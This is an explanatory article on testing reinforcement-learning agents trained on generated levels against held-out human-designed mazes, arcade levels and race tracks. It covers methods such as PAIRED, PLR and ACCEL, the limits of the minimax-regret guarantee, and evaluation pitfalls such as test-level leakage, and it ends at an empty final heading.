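# Testing reinforcement-learning agents on held-out human-designed levels and race tracks

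## How agents are trained on generated levels and tested on held-out ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The environment is usually a simulation, and an agent trained in one fixed simulation tends to overfit to it and fail when a detail changes. Researchers therefore often use a program to generate a new variant of the environment for each training episode. They then test the agent, with no further training, on variants it has never seen. In much of this literature, people designed the test variants by hand, such as labyrinths, copies of Formula 1 circuits, obstacle courses and physics puzzles.

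Researchers call each fully specified variant of an environment a level, as in video games. A held-out suite is a fixed set of test levels that the agent never trains on, and zero-shot transfer is the agent's performance on new levels without training on them.

### A maze and its generator

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents in small mazes, a setup that several later papers reused. Each maze is a 15-by-15 grid of tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 free tiles. A program places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. A block that lands on an occupied tile has no effect, so most mazes end up with fewer than 50. The agent receives only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction it is facing, so it has to search for the goal.

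Each arrangement of the agent, goal and blocks is a level. Their positions are the environment's free parameters, and the level space is the set of all levels those parameters can express. This maze has more than 10^47 possible arrangements with exactly 50 blocks, many of them with the goal walled off. The generator is the procedure that picks training levels from the level space.

An agent's return on a level is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. In this maze, an agent that reaches the goal on step M, with a limit of T steps, receives 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that never reaches it receives nothing. If the limit is 250 steps, reaching the goal on step 50 gives a reward of 0.82. The solve rate, a cruder measure, is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal.

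Unlike either of these numbers, regret measures how well the agent did relative to what the level allowed. It is the best achievable return on a level minus the agent's return. If the shortest route through a maze would earn 0.95 and the agent earns 0.82, its regret is 0.13. If it never finds the goal, its regret is 0.95. If the goal is walled off, its regret is zero because no agent could have done better.

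### Five ways of choosing training levels

Domain randomisation draws every training level at random from the level space, regardless of how the agent is performing. In the maze, this means placing the blocks at random. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes it as often a strong baseline, but one that may rarely or never produce the levels most useful for learning.

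Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing levels automatically instead, usually in response to the agent's progress, and named the problem unsupervised environment design. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains a neural network to generate levels. Two agents play every level: the protagonist, which is the agent the researchers want to produce, and the antagonist. The generator's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it gets no reward for a maze with a walled-off goal and a large reward for a maze that only the antagonist solves.

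In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) kept the random generator but also replayed past levels. Their method, PLR, stores the levels with the highest estimated learning potential, originally measured by errors in the agent's predictions of future reward. In a set share of episodes, it replays a stored level instead of generating a new one. The chance of replaying a level is (1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C, where P_S is larger for levels that rank high by score, P_C is larger for levels last played longer ago, and ρ sets the balance between the two. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still samples its stored levels with this rule, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) presents it as an alternative to uniform sampling, under which many levels contribute little to learning.

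*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced Robust PLR. The agent still plays new random levels so that the method can score them, but it learns only from replayed levels. Robust PLR also scores levels by estimated regret instead of prediction error. If half the episodes are replays, the agent learns from half the data it collects. The reason for discarding the rest is theoretical, as the next part explains.

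*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds a level-editing step. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to it, such as adding a block or moving the goal, and stores the new version if its estimated regret is high enough. This relies on the assumption that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. Where that holds, editing one high-regret level produces many others.

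### The minimax-regret guarantee

Much of the appeal of these methods comes from a theorem about worst-case performance. Domain randomisation trains an agent to do well on average over random levels, so the agent can still do very badly on a few of them. Training against a generator that minimises the agent's return does no better, because the generator soon builds unsolvable levels, from which the agent learns nothing. A generator that maximises regret is not rewarded for building such levels, because no other policy could solve them either.

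Dennis and colleagues treat PAIRED as a game and ask what happens at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. They count the generator and the antagonist as a single team whose payoff is the protagonist's regret, and they assume that the team's joint play is the best possible reply to the protagonist. Whatever the team gains the protagonist loses, so this is a zero-sum game between two players, and the minimax theorem of game theory applies. It follows that the protagonist's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is one that attains

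min over policies π of [ max over levels θ of regret(π, θ) ].

In words, at equilibrium the agent minimises its worst-case regret over the level space. No other policy has a smaller largest regret.

The theorem holds only loosely for PLR. Jiang and colleagues model its training as a mixture of replayed levels, which maximise regret and are chosen with probability p, and randomly drawn levels. At equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within 2 × (B⁺ − B⁻) × (1 − p) of the best possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest attainable returns. When p is one half, that margin equals the entire range of returns, so the bound guarantees nothing. Excluding the random levels from the learning updates removes the margin, which is the argument for Robust PLR. The same guarantee applies to ACCEL, since it also learns only from replayed levels.

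Papers often restate the minimax-regret result as a guarantee that the agent will solve every solvable level, as Parker-Holder and colleagues do in their introduction. Dennis and colleagues prove this under two further assumptions. The first is that some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible. The second is that returns fall into two bands, success and failure, each narrower than the gap between them. Their own maze reward does not meet the second assumption. A failed run gets a return of 0 and a successful one gets anything from 0.1 to almost 1, so successful returns span almost 0.9, while the gap is only 0.1. An agent that always reaches the goal, but uses nearly all its steps on a maze with a very short route, has a regret close to 0.9 on that maze. Another agent might be quick on that maze but fail on a long one where the best achievable return is 0.5. Its regret is only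 0.5, so training for minimax regret can select it over the agent that always succeeds.

The guarantee also has premises that no training run is known to satisfy, most obviously that training reaches the equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues state that they prove what holds at equilibrium, not that their methods converge to it, and Dennis and colleagues concede that learning among several agents may not converge. Jiang also points out that PAIRED may reach an equilibrium in which the generator proposes only one level and both agents solve it perfectly. None of the three can then gain by changing its strategy alone, yet the agent may do very badly on other levels. He adds that random differences between the agents and noise in the design process seem to prevent this in practice.

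Regret is also hard to measure, because it depends on the best achievable return, which is generally unknown. PAIRED substitutes the antagonist's return, which can only be too low: if both agents fail a solvable maze, the measured regret is zero. Robust PLR needs no second agent and uses one of two estimates:

- Positive value loss averages, over the steps of an episode, the amounts by which returns exceeded the agent's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. The formula is (1/T) × Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k, 0), where δ_k is the prediction error at step k and γ and λ are discount factors. Jiang and colleagues call it highly biased, since its targets depend on the agent's current, possibly poor, policy.
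- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has so far achieved on the level, R_max, and averages its distance from the predicted value V(s_t) of each state along the way: (1/T) × Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)).

The latter estimate removes some of the bias but can miss high regret. On a solvable maze that the agent has never solved, R_max is zero, so the score cannot rise above zero unless the agent predicts negative returns, even though the true regret may be close to 1. The method then tends to discard the levels on which the agent is weakest. Dissatisfaction with such estimates led to a later method, SFL, which selects levels by success rate.

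Finally, the maximum in the theorem covers only the level space. Jiang and colleagues write that their methods "cannot be expected to produce robust policies" for a target that the free parameters do not match well enough, and that choosing suitable parameters can be difficult.

If any of these premises is in doubt, the theorem doesn't guarantee how a particular trained agent will perform, so the agent has to be tested. A transfer test doesn't depend on the premises, but good results on eight mazes don't bound the worst case among 10^47 mazes. One bad result also doesn't prove that training missed the equilibrium, because in some level spaces even the best policy has high regret on some levels.

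### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

A transfer test can show different things depending on how its test levels relate to the generator. Authors call test levels out-of-distribution in three quite different situations.

Some levels are possible but very unlikely to be generated at random. In Four Rooms, one of the tests used by Dennis and colleagues, straight walls with gaps divide the grid into quarters. The number of blocks is within the training range, and Dennis and colleagues class the level as "within-distribution", but random sampling would hardly ever produce it. A uniform generator is as likely to produce Four Rooms as any other single arrangement of the same number of blocks, but very few of those arrangements have long unbroken walls, and in nearly all of them the blocks are scattered. Levels like Four Rooms lie inside the level space, so the minimax-regret guarantee covers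 them. If an agent does badly on one, and a better worst case was attainable, then either training stopped short of the equilibrium or errors in the regret estimates misdirected it.

A level may instead set a parameter beyond its training range, for example by having more blocks than any training maze. Whether it does depends on the agent being tested. One maze in the same study had 50 blocks. According to Jiang and colleagues, the domain-randomisation agents had trained with a budget of 25 blocks, so this maze had twice their maximum. PAIRED's generator had a budget of 50, so the maze was at the limit of its range. Comparing the two methods on that maze therefore partly compares their block budgets.

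In the remaining case, the generator cannot produce the test level. Jiang and colleagues trained driving agents on closed tracks, each a smooth curve defined by up to 12 control points, and tested them on copies of real Formula 1 circuits, which need more than 12 points to describe. No setting of the training parameters produces such a circuit, so the theorem does not cover it. If an agent drives it well, that must be because generated and real tracks have enough in common, such as hairpin bends.

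The same level can belong to different categories, depending on whether the training generator can produce it. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on generated terrain and tested it on courses that included a flight of stairs. In one experiment, the generator had eight parameters and could make stairs. In another, it had five and could not, so the stairs were inexpressible. An in-distribution test instead uses new levels from the generator that supplied the training levels, and it measures how well the agent learned to handle what that generator typically produces.

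### How the choice of test can reverse a ranking

These distinctions affect which agent performs best. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues describe a toy environment where the agent makes one choice and receives one payoff. The table below evaluates their formulas for a maximum payoff of 1, a replay probability of 0.5, a constant ε of 0.01 and 11 levels, numbered 0 to 10. An agent playing an "even mix" picks one of two policies at random in each episode, so its payoffs are averages.

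| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Each of levels 2–10 | Mean over all 11 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Even mix of 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Even mix of 2 and 3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The best achievable payoff is 1 on levels 0 and 1 and 0.26 on each of the other nine. An even mix of policies 2 and 3 earns 0.26 on every level, so it is optimal on those nine but has a regret of 0.74 on levels 0 and 1. An even mix of policies 0 and 1 earns 0.50 on levels 0 and 1 and nothing on the rest, where its regret is 0.26. Its worst-case regret is therefore 0.50, the lowest any policy can reach, which makes it the minimax-regret choice. Domain randomisation, which trains for average return on random levels, favours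 policies 2 and 3.

On an in-distribution test, with levels drawn at random, the mix of 2 and 3 scores 0.26 and the mix of 0 and 1 scores 0.09. On a held-out suite of levels 0 and 1, the ranking reverses, with scores of 0.26 and 0.50 respectively. If a suite combines both kinds of level, the two agents score the same when levels 0 and 1 make up 52% of it. The mix of 2 and 3 is therefore the better choice for someone who expects levels like the random ones, but not for someone who is more concerned about the rare levels 0 and 1. A suite's score can show which agent to prefer only if the suite resembles the levels that matter.

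Jiang and colleagues designed the example to show how ordinary PLR can fail. An agent that learns half from high-regret replays and half from random levels may settle on policies 2 and 3. Their calculation assumes that policies 0 and 1 earn nothing on the random half, which is a good approximation only when the level space is large. With a uniform draw and the values used here, that training favors policies 2 and 3 once there are more than 50 levels, but not when there are 11.

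### Seeds and averages

Training involves chance, from the initial settings of the neural network to the order of the levels, so two runs of one method can produce agents of very different quality. Researchers therefore repeat the training several times, calling each independent run a seed, and average the results. Dennis and colleagues used five seeds and gave each agent ten attempts at every test maze; for their maze tests, Jiang and colleagues used ten seeds and 100 attempts. Extra attempts measure a particular agent's performance more precisely, but researchers need extra seeds to learn how reliably the method produces such agents, because each seed adds only one agent to the sample.

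Parker-Holder and colleagues report their combined results as an interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the middle half. Suppose eight runs have solve rates of 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. The plain mean is 0.79, pulled down by the one failed run, while the IQM is 0.875. This stability is useful for comparing training methods on a handful of seeds, but the IQM can hide a lack of robustness because it discards the worst results. If every run of a method always solved seven test mazes and never solved the eighth, the pooled IQM would be a perfect 1.0. Parker-Holder and colleagues also give results for each maze, which would reveal such a failure. Some later work on robot navigation instead averages only over the levels on which an agent does worst, a measure known as conditional value at risk.

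## Arcade games: generated levels for training, human-designed levels for testing

Two years before PAIRED, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on generated levels of four arcade games and tested them on human-designed levels (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, 2018). Most researchers at the time reported an agent's score on the same levels it had trained on. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues had already warned that this can lead to overfitting, and proposed scoring agents on many environments drawn from a distribution (*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*). Nichol, Pfau and colleagues split 58 levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into 47 for training and 11 for testing (*Gotta Learn Fast*, 2018). Unlike Justesen and colleagues, they let an agent practise on each test level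 for a million steps, so their benchmark does not measure zero-shot transfer.

### The games and their generators

The four games come from General Video Game AI (GVG-AI), a collection of more than 160 simple two-dimensional games in which each level is a grid of text characters. The agent receives the pixels on the screen, any change in the score, and whether it has won or lost. Each of the four games has five human-designed levels, numbered 0 to 4, and Justesen and colleagues wrote a level generator for each.

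- In Zelda, the player collects a key and leaves through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. The generator builds a maze, removes some walls at random, and places the key, the door and the enemies far from the player.
- In Solarfox, a ship that never stops moving collects gems while avoiding bullets and the edges of the map. The generator lays out gems in one half or one quarter of the map and repeats the pattern over the rest.
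- In Frogs, a version of *Frogger*, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. The generator makes each row in between a road, water or forest, then adds cars to the roads and logs to the water.
- In Boulderdash, the player collects at least ten gems and then leaves through a door, avoiding enemies and falling boulders. The generator creates a cave with a cellular automaton, a procedure that repeatedly updates each tile according to its neighbours, and scatters the other objects at random.

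Every generator has a difficulty parameter between 0 and 1. Higher values add hazards and collectible objects and make the layout more complex. In Frogs and Boulderdash, they also enlarge the area the player can move in. The number of possible levels grows from about 10^8 at low difficulty to 10^24 at high difficulty.

Justesen and colleagues compared two main ways of using the generators. The fixed-difficulty agent plays a new level of difficulty 1 in every episode. The progressive agent starts at difficulty 0, and the difficulty rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss. If the agent wins with probability p, the expected change per episode is 0.01 × (2p − 1), so the levels get harder on average only while the agent wins more than half of them. The agent needs 100 more wins than losses to reach difficulty 1. The progressive method is a simple form of unsupervised environment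 design, although it adjusts only the difficulty and does not choose individual levels.

The standard design used four training runs per method and 30 test episodes per run on each test set. The test sets were 30 generated levels of difficulty 0.5, 30 generated levels of difficulty 1, and the human-designed levels. Solarfox had only three progressive runs and one fixed-difficulty run. The standard number of runs is slightly uncertain because the main text gives four and a figure caption gives five.

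### Results in the four games

The table gives average scores, each followed by the highest possible score. Each score for human-designed levels is the average of the study's separate results for the five levels. Training lasted 100 million steps in Zelda, 60 million in Boulderdash and 40 million in the other two games.

| Game | Training | Generated levels, difficulty 1 | Human-designed levels | Random actions on human-designed levels |
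|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | Progressive | 0.57 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Frogs | Fixed | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Solarfox | Progressive | 21.40 of 51.83 | 17.30 of 46 | −2.51 |
| Solarfox | Fixed | 32.43 of 51.83 | 28.39 of 46 | −2.51 |
| Zelda | Progressive | 4.51 of 6.87 | 2.41 of 8.40 | 0.09 |
| Zelda | Fixed | 4.38 of 6.87 | 1.39 of 8.40 | 0.09 |
| Boulderdash | Progressive | 4.86 of 29.80 | 1.77 of 50 | 2.05 |
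| Boulderdash | Fixed | 8.32 of 29.80 | 6.97 of 50 | 2.05 |

Training on generated levels transferred to human-designed levels in Solarfox but not in Frogs. In Frogs, the progressive agent won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. The fixed-difficulty agent learned nothing, probably because an agent that starts on full-sized levels almost never reaches the goal by chance, and its score stays at zero until it does. In Solarfox, the fixed-difficulty agent earned about 63% of the available points on generated levels and 62% on human-designed ones. This was the best transfer in the study, but it comes from a single training run.

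In Zelda, the progressive agent scored between 0.88 and 3.74 on the human-designed levels, well above random play but far below the maximum. These scores are a poor measure of how often it won. According to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020), the key and the door are worth one point each and every enemy is worth two, so on a level with three enemies an agent can earn six of the eight points without touching the key. Justesen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in replays, where their agent reliably killed or avoided enemies but only sometimes took the key and left.

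Boulderdash is harder to interpret. The fixed-difficulty agent's score fell only from 8.32 points on hard generated levels to 6.97 on human-designed ones, but its share of the available points halved, from 28% to 14%. The human-designed levels offer more points, and an agent that dies early cannot reach most of them. The progressive agent stalled at a difficulty of about 0.2 during training and scored below random play on three of the five human-designed levels. It failed partly because it had not learned the game, whereas the progressive Frogs agent had learned its game but could not transfer that skill to human-designed levels.

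### Overfitting to levels and overfitting to a generator

Justesen and colleagues also trained Zelda agents directly on human-designed levels. An agent trained only on level 0 scored 6.97 there and between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four. Another, trained on levels 0 to 3, scored 6.95, 7.17, 7.20 and 8.17 on them, but only 1.91 on level 4, where the maximum is 8. Both agents had overfitted to individual levels. They had learned responses to particular situations and little that worked elsewhere.

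Training on a new level every episode prevents this kind of memorisation, since the agent seldom or never sees a level twice. But the agent can still fail in another way, which Justesen and colleagues describe as overfitting to the distribution of generated levels. It can rely on any regularity that the generator's rules produce, and that regularity no longer helps on levels built in another way. The progressive Frogs agent is the clearest case. It handled new levels from its generator but failed on every level from elsewhere.

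Changing only the generator's difficulty setting may be enough to lower an agent's score. After 60 million steps, the fixed-difficulty Zelda agent scored 3.56 at difficulty 1 but 0.27 at difficulty 0.5, where random play earns 0.38. After 100 million steps, it scored 3.05 at difficulty 0.5, so the earlier low score was either temporary or a misprint. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites work in which agents regularly overfitted to one training distribution when training and testing used different difficulty settings.

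Testing on new levels from the training generator can reveal whether an agent has memorised its training levels, but not whether it has overfitted to the generator, because the new levels share the regularities of the old ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar point about the common practice of training on the whole range of a generator and holding back a few random levels for testing. It argues that such a test checks for little beyond memorisation, though it is still better than testing on the training levels. Procgen, the benchmark introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), takes its training and test levels from the same generators. It uses generated levels because agents on the *Sonic* benchmark struggled to generalise from the few training levels, and progress was hard to measure.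 Generated levels allow a large test set, but because training and testing share the same generators, the benchmark cannot show whether agents depend on them.

Training on more levels did not always lead to higher scores. After 60 million steps, the agent trained on four human-designed Zelda levels scored 1.91 on level 4, about twice the 0.96 scored by the progressive agent, which had trained on a new level every episode. One test level is weak evidence, but the result suggests that training on a few levels similar to the test level can work better than training on many dissimilar ones. It is also an exception to the study's conclusion that the progressive method was superior in Zelda on both generated and human-designed levels.

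### Comparing the level distributions

To see how closely the generated levels resembled the human-designed ones, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of difficulty 1 for each game. They converted each level into a list of zeros and ones recording which type of object stood on which tile. Principal component analysis reduced each list to two numbers that preserved as much of the variation between levels as possible, so each level could be plotted as a point. A clustering algorithm then grouped nearby points and marked isolated ones as outliers. The researchers processed the human-designed levels in the same way.

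In Solarfox, the generated levels formed three groups, with green gems, blue gems, or both. The human-designed levels fell into the two single-colour groups. The Zelda levels formed one group with no outliers. The generated Boulderdash levels also formed one group, but all five human-designed levels lay far outside it, probably because they have a fixed amount of open space while the generated ones are more varied and cave-like. The Frogs levels split into 19 groups. Human-designed levels 0 to 3 lay near one small group, and level 4 was the most distant outlier because it has a river on the starting row, which the generator cannot produce.

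That river may explain the failure on level 4, but not the failures on the other four Frogs levels, and Justesen and colleagues concede that the cause is unclear. Distance on the map also predicts transfer poorly in the other games. Scores fell by almost half on the human-designed Zelda levels, even though these lie inside the generated group. On the Boulderdash levels, which are distant outliers, the fixed-difficulty agent still earned more than three times as many points as random play.

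One problem is that the map compares levels tile by tile. Moving a river up one row changes many entries in the list, although a player would cross it in much the same way. Changing an enemy's type changes only a couple of entries but can make a level much harder. Balla and colleagues point out that Zelda has three enemy types that move at different speeds. Level 0 has three enemies of one type, while level 1 has one of each, and their agents hardly ever won either level after training on both together. That difference would barely affect a map dominated by walls and open space.

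### The leak from test levels to training levels

A flaw in the design let information about the test levels leak into training in all four games. Justesen and colleagues wrote the generators "after analyzing the core components in the human-designed levels", which were also the test levels. The agents never trained on those levels, but they trained on levels generated by programs whose programmers had studied them. A good score may therefore mean that the agent learned the game in a general way or that the programmers imitated the test levels well, and the experiment provides no way to tell which. For instance, if the repeated gem patterns in the Solarfox generator came from the human-designed levels, the agent's success in that game is partly due to the programmers.

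The programmer had seen the test levels. This leak makes transfer easier, so it casts more doubt on the agents' successes than on failures such as the one in Frogs. Justesen and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that transfer to human-designed levels depends heavily on the generator's design. The study also appeared under a more confident title, *Procedural Level Generation Improves Generality of Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

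They suggest using their maps to make generated levels more like human-designed ones. This makes sense when the developer knows which levels the agent will face, but if the same levels were then used for testing, more information about the test would leak into training. The result would measure how well the agent plays those five levels, and would be much weaker evidence of how it would play levels that nobody on the project had seen.

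### What a cleaner test would need

The simplest remedy is to finish the generator before anyone who works on it sees the test levels, and to have other people design those levels. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) did the second of these for Zelda in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, using 45 new levels by two designers who did not co-write the paper. They trained their agents on the five original levels instead of generated ones. The agents won 76.7% of their attempts on those levels and 0.4% on the new ones. When Ye and colleagues centred the image on the player, turned it to match the player's direction and cropped it to the immediate surroundings, the win rate on the new levels rose to 22.0%. The levels were the same in both conditions, so poor transfer can come from how an agent sees a level as well as from which levels it trained on.

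Ye and colleagues also reversed the original experiment by training on human-designed levels and testing on 50 levels from the 2018 generators. In a modified version of Solarfox, agents won 49.0% of attempts with the ordinary view and 90.7% with a centred and cropped view. In Boulderdash, no version of the agent won more than 1.0% of attempts. Agents transferred well in both directions in Solarfox, which would be expected if its generator closely imitates the human-designed levels.

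Researchers also need separate levels for development and for the final test, since repeated feedback on a test level lets them tune their methods to it. In the contest described in OpenAI's *Retro Contest Results*, entrants could follow their scores on five roughly made *Sonic* levels. For the final ranking, the organisers ran each of the top ten agents three times on each of 11 other levels by skilled designers, and the order changed.

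Researchers also need to check that good agents do better than bad ones on the test levels. In Missile Command, another GVG-AI game, the player has to protect cities from missiles. Balla and colleagues found that one of its five human-designed levels has more cities than missiles, so the player always wins. Some of their agents had a 100% win rate on that level despite getting the lowest possible score, −7 points. With only five levels, this one adds 20 percentage points to an agent's average win rate.

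Finally, a test meant to explain a failure has to vary one feature at a time. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends environments in which a program fills in some details while researchers control the rest. For Frogs, they could take levels the agent usually wins, put a river on the starting row and change nothing else. A sharp fall in the win rate would show that the river is a cause, which the five original levels and the map could not show.

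### The study's place in later research

Risi and Togelius (2019), two of the study's authors, report in their review *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* that OpenAI later used a similar method, raising the difficulty as the agent improved, to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The simulated cube was 5.7 cm wide at first, and later in training its width varied from 5.47 to 6.13 cm. The review also describes a "content gap" between simulation and reality, meaning that simulated scenes cover only some of the situations a robot will meet, and the robot will probably fail in those that differ too much from its training.

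The agents in the 2018 study learned with an older algorithm, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C). In A2C, one output of a neural network chooses actions and another predicts future reward, and actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely. In 2020, Balla and colleagues described two newer algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, as generally more stable but slower to train. Ye and colleagues suspected that their small network, which had the same basic structure as the one in the 2018 study, limited transfer, and they suggested a larger one. A current algorithm and a larger network might well score higher in all four games, but the 2018 results cannot show whether the gap between generated and human-designed levels would also shrink.

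## Hand-designed mazes

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers tested PAIRED, PLR, Robust PLR and ACCEL on overlapping sets of hand-designed mazes, and their results disagree. PAIRED beat domain randomisation in 2020 but lost to it in 2021. ACCEL came close to a perfect score in 2022, but in a 2026 rerun it solved the mazes in about two thirds of its attempts. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in training mazes, training length and tuning.

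### The task and the test mazes

As described in the first section, the agent must find a goal in a 15-by-15 grid while seeing only a small part of it. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It receives the direction it is facing and the 7-by-7 patch of tiles in front of it. It earns a reward of 1 − T/250 if it reaches the goal on step T, and nothing if it has not arrived after 250 steps. Dennis and colleagues had used a 5-by-5 patch and a slightly smaller time penalty.

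Four of the test mazes in the 2020 study have a deliberate structure:

- Four Rooms has walls that divide the grid into quarters. The agent can usually reach the goal by a nearly straight route.
- SixteenRooms is a grid of small rooms, and the agent may have to pass through many of them.
- Labyrinth is a spiral.
- Maze has corridors that repeatedly branch in two (a binary-tree maze), so the agent has to back out of dead ends.

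Jiang and colleagues kept the last three and added five more. Labyrinth2 is a rotated copy of Labyrinth, Maze2 is another binary-tree maze, and SixteenRooms2 is a second maze of the sixteen-room type. A program generates a new layout of the other two for every attempt, so they are not hand-designed. It generates the whole maze in PerfectMaze, and in LargeCorridor it puts the goal at the end of a randomly chosen corridor, so the agent may have to try several.

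### Which test mazes the generators could produce

A generator's block budget, the number of blocks it may try to place, determines which test mazes could have appeared in training. The estimates below assume that walls are one tile thick, doorways are one tile wide and each layout fills the 13-by-13 interior.

| Test maze | Calculation | Blocks needed | Possible with 25 blocks | Possible with 50 blocks |
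|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 2 crossing walls (25 tiles) minus 4 doorways | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| SixteenRooms | 6 crossing walls (69 tiles) minus 24 doorways | 45 | No | Yes |
| Labyrinth and Maze | 169 tiles minus 49 corridor cells and 48 openings | 72 | No | No |

The last row applies to any maze with one-tile corridors and exactly one route between any two places. Such a maze has 7 × 7 = 49 cells on alternate tiles, and joining them without creating a loop takes 48 openings. The SixteenRooms estimate assumes a doorway between every pair of neighbouring rooms. Each missing doorway adds a block, so a version missing more than five doorways would exceed a budget of 50 blocks.

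By these estimates, the minimax-regret guarantee covers Four Rooms with a budget of either 25 or 50 blocks and SixteenRooms only with 50, but it doesn't cover Labyrinth or Maze with either budget. An agent that solves those last two mazes after training with 25 or 50 blocks has therefore generalized to levels outside its training level space, as the driving agents did on Formula 1 circuits.

Random placement usually leaves fewer blocks than the budget allows. With a budget of B, the expected number of blocks is about 169 × (1 − (168/169)^B). A budget of 25 gives about 23 blocks on average, covering about 14% of the interior, and a budget of 50 gives about 43 blocks, covering about 26%. In a full maze, walls cover 43% of the interior.

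### The 2020 results

In the 2020 study, PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained with domain randomisation never solved either. Agents from minimax training, in which the generator is trained only to minimise the agent's return, solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze. The methods' success rates were much closer on the easier mazes.

These percentages come from five seeds with ten attempts each. The 40% on Labyrinth could mean that all five agents solved it fairly often, or that two always solved it and three never did. The average does not distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters to someone who needs one reliable agent.

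Dennis and colleagues attribute PAIRED's success to the complexity of its training mazes. Within the agent's small field of view, these looked much like parts of a real maze, although the generator had not been told what a maze was. This explanation is plausible, but the complexity data do not describe the training of the agents that took the transfer tests, because the two sets of results come from differently tuned runs. To measure complexity, they chose the settings that produced the longest solved routes, and the agents learned from the ordinary reward. Under the settings they chose for the transfer tests, the agents learned from regret instead.

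### The 2021 rerun

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten seeds, 100 attempts per maze and a budget of 25 blocks for every method. Training lasted 250 million steps, except in the last column of the table, which shows results after 500 million. The scores are averages, most with a standard error of about 0.1.

| Test maze | Domain randomisation | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, 500M steps |
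|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

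Robust PLR learns from only half the steps it collects, so it needs 500 million steps to make as many updates as PLR makes in 250 million. Its lead over PLR and domain randomisation is statistically significant when the methods make equal numbers of updates. After equal numbers of steps, it leads PLR by 0.1, about the size of the standard errors. Minimax training scored 0.0 on average. REPAIRED, which adds Robust PLR's replay to PAIRED, scored 0.4.

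Jiang and colleagues label these numbers as returns, but some of them look more like solve rates. A mean return that rounds to 1.0 requires the agent to reach the goal in about 12 steps, since 1 − 12/250 is 0.952. That seems unlikely in SixteenRooms, where the agent may have to cross many rooms. If the numbers are returns, they understate how often agents reached the goal, particularly in mazes with long routes.

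PAIRED ranked above domain randomisation in the 2020 study, but here its mean was half as high. Nearly all of the gap came from the five mazes that were not in that study. On the three original mazes (SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze), domain randomisation averaged 0.37 and PAIRED 0.33, practically a tie. On the five added mazes, the averages were 0.38 and 0.12, mainly because PAIRED failed on SixteenRooms2 and PerfectMaze and did poorly on LargeCorridor. Results from the original mazes alone would have shown that PAIRED had lost its advantage, but not that it was worse.

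PAIRED also trained for only 250 million steps in the rerun, compared with three billion for its 2020 scores. A learned generator adapts slowly, and Jiang and colleagues found that the complexity of PAIRED's mazes was still rising late in training. The rerun is therefore good evidence that PAIRED learns slowly, but weaker evidence about how well it would eventually perform. Even so, PLR and Robust PLR overtook PAIRED's 2020 scores well before 250 million steps.

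### Unequal block budgets

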